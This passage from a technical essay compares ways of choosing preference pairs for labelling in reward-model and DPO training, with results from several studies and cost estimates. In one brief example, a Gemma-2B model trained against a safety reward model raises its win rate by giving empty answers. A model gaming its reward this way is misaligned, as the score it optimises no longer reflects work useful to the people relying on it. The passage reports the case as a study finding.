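With ε at 20%, no variance can exceed five times its value under random selection. This bound holds for whatever features the network learns later, because it depends only on which pairs have labels. A D-optimal design has no such guarantee, as the example with the real sources showed. As with the labels reserved for checks, the extra labeling is limited, and matching a fully D-optimal set on the features known today takes at most 25% more labels.

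The random pairs must come from the current policy's completions in each round, after unusable text is filtered out. Otherwise they have the same gaps as the original pool. The guarantee follows from algebra, but the best size for the random share has to be found by experiment, and it can't be determined from the experiments in this section.

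## Testing a selection rule against random choice

Random selection takes almost no work and covers the whole pool, so any other rule has to beat it by enough to justify the extra work. Many published comparisons can't show whether a rule does, because the rule being tested also had a larger pool, a better-tuned training run or an unusually favorable judge.

### What a fair test keeps the same

In a fair test, every rule uses the same candidate pool, number of labels and training procedure. People supply the labels. The prompts for the final evaluation come from actual use and do not appear in the pool. Each rule needs several runs with different random seeds, because runs of the same rule can produce noticeably different models.

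The label count should include the labels used to build the selector. The rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, for example, estimate uncertainty from the features of a Skywork reward model, and Skywork's developers trained their reward models on millions of preference pairs. A developer in a new field may have no such model.

A test should compare a computed design with both plain and stratified random selection. Plain random selection draws pairs uniformly from the pool. Stratified random selection fixes in advance how many pairs come from each type of prompt and each combination of source models, then draws at random within those groups. If the computed design beats the plain version but not the stratified one, its advantage came from even coverage, which a developer can get without embeddings.

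The judge that supplied the training labels should not be the only one to score the result. In one experiment in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a Gemma-2B model trained against a safety reward model gave empty answers to all 16 sample prompts, even though its win rate under that reward model had risen above 70%.

Human evaluation takes a lot of labels too. If people prefer one policy's answers to another's 55% of the time, a developer needs about 785 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. A cheaper first test is to hide the labels of an existing human-labelled dataset and reveal only those that each rule selects. This test can't measure the value of a second opinion on the same pair, because each pair has only one label.

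### Why simulated labels favour the design

Many experiments replace annotators with a simulator that draws labels from the Bradley-Terry model. The simulator's reward may also be linear in the same features that the design uses, as it was in the tests of Dope. The design's assumptions are then exactly true, so concentrating its labels on a few pairs does not hurt its results.

Suppose a developer has 500 labels to estimate the weight of one feature, and all pairs are near-ties. Random selection labels 500 pairs that differ by one unit. The design selects 100 pairs that differ by two units and labels each of them five times. If the reward depends only on that feature, the design's estimate has a quarter of the variance, so the design seems to need a quarter of the labels. Now suppose the reward gap also depends on something the features don't capture, which varies from pair to pair with a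 variance of 1. The design's variance is then 45% of random selection's, so it needs almost half as many labels as random selection, rather than a quarter.

The large saving that Asghari and colleagues reported also came from a Bradley-Terry simulator, which both supplied the labels and scored the final models. But their study includes a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of selection. Two versions of their method each generate 16 completions per prompt. One version gets a label for a random pair, and the other for the pair whose predicted win rate varies most across 100 small networks. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the networks' predictions varied least for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" against "Neutral." The researchers attribute a large separate gain to this kind of selection.

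*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested selection with both simulated and human labels, but on control tasks such as simulated walking robots, not text. Five methods each learned a reward model from 60 comparisons between short movement sequences. The comparisons were chosen either at random or by expected information gain (the BALD score). Selecting by information gain clearly beat random selection for three of the five methods when labels were simulated from a Bradley-Terry model, but it didn't beat random selection for any of them when the labels came from crowdworkers.

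The researchers suspect that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which a single reward can't represent. None of the methods fitted the human labels well, so the problem may lie as much in the reward models as in the selection rule. But simulated labels can't reveal this kind of failure. Even with simulated labels, all the actively trained reward models led to similar performance after reinforcement learning, including those that fitted preferences best.

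### Nine rules on one pool

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares nine selection rules. Thirty open models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 61,000 prompts. For each prompt, a rule picked two of the 30 completions. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters then scored both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the completion with the higher average counted as the preferred one.

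Five of the rules use an estimated reward for every completion and a range of plausible values around it. Both come from 20 small networks, which the researchers updated after every 64 prompts. Suppose the estimates for four completions are:

| Completion | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| D | 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 |

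InfoMax picks C and D, the pair with the widest range of plausible win rates, because C might beat D anywhere from 25% to 96% of the time. Double Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for every completion and takes the completion with the highest reward, then redraws until a different completion has the highest, so it picks A and B. MaxMinLCB also picks A and B. It takes the completion with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival, then the rival most likely to beat it.

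The other two rules are new and are designed to pair completions with very different scores. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in score, here A and D. Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the highest-scoring completion from one random draw of the scores and the lowest-scoring completion from another, which usually gives A and D as well.

The researchers used each rule's data to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The DPO column below shows the average gain on four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored the reward models on RewardBench 2. The last two columns give the judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected completions.

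| Rule | Pair it picks | DPO gain | RewardBench 2 gain | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback | best of four random completions and one of the other three | +0.036 | +0.287 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| MaxMin | best and worst of 30, after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
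| InfoMax | widest range of plausible win rates | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two likely winners | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | safest winner and its closest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | likely best and likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

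For DPO, the four rules that select for contrast did far better than the others. DeltaUCB also beat random selection by at least 0.06 on three other sets of prompts. With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. InfoMax, the rule most similar in approach to optimal design, did worse than random selection.

Much of DeltaUCB's lead over random selection comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges open-ended answers. Without it, the lead falls from 0.074 to 0.031.

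The results for reward models are much closer. The researchers count a difference of 0.008 in the DPO average, or 0.02 on RewardBench 2, as significant. By that standard, DeltaUCB easily beats random selection and InfoMax just fails to. But the thresholds are lenient. Judging by the variation between five seeds of DeltaUCB, two runs of the same rule would differ by at least 0.008 in the DPO average about 35% of the time, and by at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 about 20% of the time.

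DeltaUCB's five-seed averages were also lower than the figures in the table, at +0.101 for DPO and +0.282 on RewardBench 2, where it practically tied with random selection's +0.278. Tuning may have contributed to the drop. The researchers tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each uncertainty-based rule and kept those that scored best on the evaluation benchmarks, while random selection had no settings to tune. DeltaUCB led on RewardBench 2 for all four sets of prompts, so it may have a small real advantage there. Its DPO advantage is too large to be explained by tuning or differences between seeds.

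DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection depends on the training method. Under IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO with different loss functions, DeltaUCB gained 0.126 and 0.175, while random selection gained 0.123 and 0.166.

DeltaQwen has the best DPO result and by far the worst reward model. It compares the same two models on every prompt, so the difference vectors of its 61,000 pairs probably all point in similar directions and cover only a few combinations of features. The researchers also attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity.

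The experiments lack a useful baseline, a stratified random rule that pairs a random strong model with a random weak one from the pool of 30. This rule would have DeltaQwen's contrast and more variety, and it wouldn't need uncertainty estimates. Without it, we can't tell how much of DeltaUCB's gain comes from adaptive selection and how much comes from mixing strong and weak models.

### Why obvious pairs can train a model well

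A pair with a large reward gap has a predictable winner, so its label carries little Fisher information. Such pairs still succeed in DPO, which seems to contradict the theory. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposing that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two completions even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

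The first test of this used a trivial quality, the number of bold headings in an answer. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 5.9 headings per answer before further training. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but using DPO to train it to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original 5.9.

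This happens because every implied reward gap is zero at the start of DPO training, so the gradient from each label pushes the model towards the winner with the same strength, whatever the true gap. If the better completion wins with probability p, the average push towards it is proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

| Reward gap | Win rate | Information about the gap | Average push towards the better completion |
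|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.96 |

When two responses have equal rewards, the training updates from their labels cancel out. When the rewards differ by 4, nearly all the updates favor the better response. The developer learns almost nothing new from these labels, but the language model has not yet been trained on what the developer already knows. Fisher information measures how much a label adds to an estimate of the reward, whereas early DPO training depends on how consistently the labels move the model in a useful direction.

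A developer therefore shouldn't pay for labels on these pairs. If the larger model almost always writes the better answer, the developer can assume its answer is the better one, as DeltaQwen does. But such pairs indicate how the model should change without indicating by how much. In the heading experiment, the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

The approach also works at a realistic scale. Geng and colleagues trained the same Tülu model on pairs of answers, with the answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled as preferred to the one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Tülu model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu data gave 63.0, although that data used answers from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements.

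They then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. They suspect this happened because training lowered the probability of rejected answers that were much better than the model's own.

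Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put the emphasis elsewhere. In their experiments, better preferred completions consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also derive the policy that DPO would reach if it minimised its loss exactly and the preferred and rejected completions were drawn independently:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · [π₊(y | x) / π₋(y | x)]^(1/β)

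Here π₊ and π₋ are the distributions of preferred and rejected completions. If they are the same, the ratio is one everywhere and training changes nothing. If a good completion never appears in the data, DPO does not directly train the model to make it more likely.

The *ActiveUltraFeedback* scores suggest that the quality of the preferred completion and its contrast with the rejected one both matter. Double Thompson sampling had some of the best preferred completions, averaging 4.86, but its rejected ones averaged 4.58 and it gained only 0.023. The rejected completion probably has to be clearly worse, and beyond that its exact quality matters less than the preferred completion's.

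### When all the candidates come from one model

In online DPO, the current policy writes all the candidates, so no weak model supplies the contrast. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used this setting to test the two-stage rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which favours uncertain prompts and large implied reward gaps. The paper gave the rule and random selection the same labelling budget and ran each with three seeds on four models with at most 7 billion parameters.

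Random selection had a higher average win rate than the two-stage rule in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and a lower one in the other 10. It won all six comparisons that used judges from the GPT-5 family, the strongest in the study. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between seeds.

The two-stage rule's one apparent advantage was that it preserved accuracy on standard benchmarks. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using a safety reward model, its average accuracy on these benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random selection and hardly changed with the two-stage rule. With another weak judge, it fell by 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 points with the two-stage rule.

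These averages come from only three runs each. The standard deviation for the 9.6-point drop was 15.9, which would result if one run had collapsed by about 28 points and the other two had barely changed. Scores also collapsed in other cases with the two-stage rule. On general instructions, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with it and gained 1.1 with random selection. The rule may therefore make training more stable for some fragile models, but the evidence is weak.

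The study tested one heuristic, not D-optimality or any other criterion from design theory, so its results can't rule those out. They also don't contradict *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the gain depended heavily on the pool. In a separate test in that paper, double reversed Thompson sampling gained 0.112 with all 30 source models but only 0.017 with the 15 largest. With the five largest and five smallest, it gained 0.090. When all the completions are good, there is little contrast between them for a selection rule to use.

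### When selection pays for itself

Let p be the full cost of a randomly chosen label, including the two completions, and let s be the extra cost of selecting a pair. If random selection needs N labels and the other rule needs N/r, the costs are Np and (N/r)(p + s). Selection is cheaper when

(r − 1) · p > s

A rule that halves the number of labels has r = 2, so it pays when selecting a pair costs less than a label.

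*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports enough detail to estimate costs for a case where labels are cheap. Generating all 30 completions for every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them all took another 600, and selection took 32. Random choice would need only two completions and two judgements per prompt, or about 80 GPU-hours in total. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is 0.4 cents per label. The 28 extra completions and the selection step add 592 GPU-hours, or 2.9 cents per label. Selection therefore saves money only if r is above 8.4.

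For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs beat 60,000 random ones, so r is at least 6 to 12 and the method roughly breaks even. DeltaQwen is better value for DPO because it needs only two completions per prompt and no judge. For reward models, about 40,000 selected pairs matched the full original dataset, which suggests an r of about 1.5 at best. The method then saves money only if a label costs more than about 6 cents, which is true of nearly all human annotators but not of most AI judges.

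If a lawyer's judgement costs $42 and the selection cost is unchanged, selection breaks even at an r of only 1.0007. At an r of 1.5, a developer can replace 1,500 random labels with 1,000 selected ones and save about $21,000. At an r of 0.9, the developer needs 167 extra labels to match those 1,500 random ones, which adds about $7,000. With expert labels, the cost of selection therefore hardly matters, and the main risk is choosing a rule that does worse than random choice.

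Testing the rule first may cost more than the rule could save. Detecting a 55% win rate would take 785 comparisons, which would cost about $33,000 at the same price. To justify the expense, a developer would have to reuse the rule on later projects, or test it with cheaper annotators and hope that the result carries over.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the two-stage rule, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. If a cycle covers 64 labels, as the training settings suggest, the extra computing time costs about 0.2 cents per label, which matters when an AI judge provides the labels but not when a person does. Waiting can cost more than computing, since a lawyer paid $125 an hour who sits idle for those three minutes costs about $6.

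### Balanced, computed or adaptive

For a small, fixed set of items, such as six checkpoints, a balanced design is the best choice unless the developer already knows that some items are far better than others. It needs no features and no estimated win rates, and it loses little when the items are close. It also compares every pair directly, so the labels can reveal a cycle.

A fixed computed design suits a developer who is training a reward model on embeddings and has to order human labels in one or two large batches. It helps most when some kinds of prompt or completion are much rarer than others in the pool. The evidence for it is still indirect, because Dope's savings came from simulated labels and Han and colleagues used weak baselines. But at a dollar or more per label, even a modest saving would easily cover the cost of computing the design. The design should include some random pairs,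 partly so that the developer can compare the two kinds of data afterwards. If the pool is varied and even, stratified random selection is simpler and probably almost as good.

Adaptive selection needs a judge that answers quickly and several labels per feature to make its estimated win rates useful. A small final layer on frozen embeddings with an AI judge meets both conditions, and Shen and colleagues found clear gains with this setup. But AI labels are so cheap that the gains often won't cover the cost of a large pool. With human annotators, a reasonable compromise is to label a fixed first batch and then make a few weekly updates, though no published test seems to show that this beats random selection on human labels from many annotators.

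For DPO on a fixed dataset, the contrast between the two completions matters more than how informative their label is. A developer can pair completions from strong and weak models without paying for labels, and save the human budget for evaluation or for the closer pairs needed to train a reward model. If a capable current policy writes all the completions, random pairs are the sensible default.

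A developer who can collect only a few hundred expert labels should spread them evenly across prompt types and source models, and choose which items to label at random within each group. An adaptive rule needs more labels than that to learn from, and expert labels are too expensive to spend on testing one.
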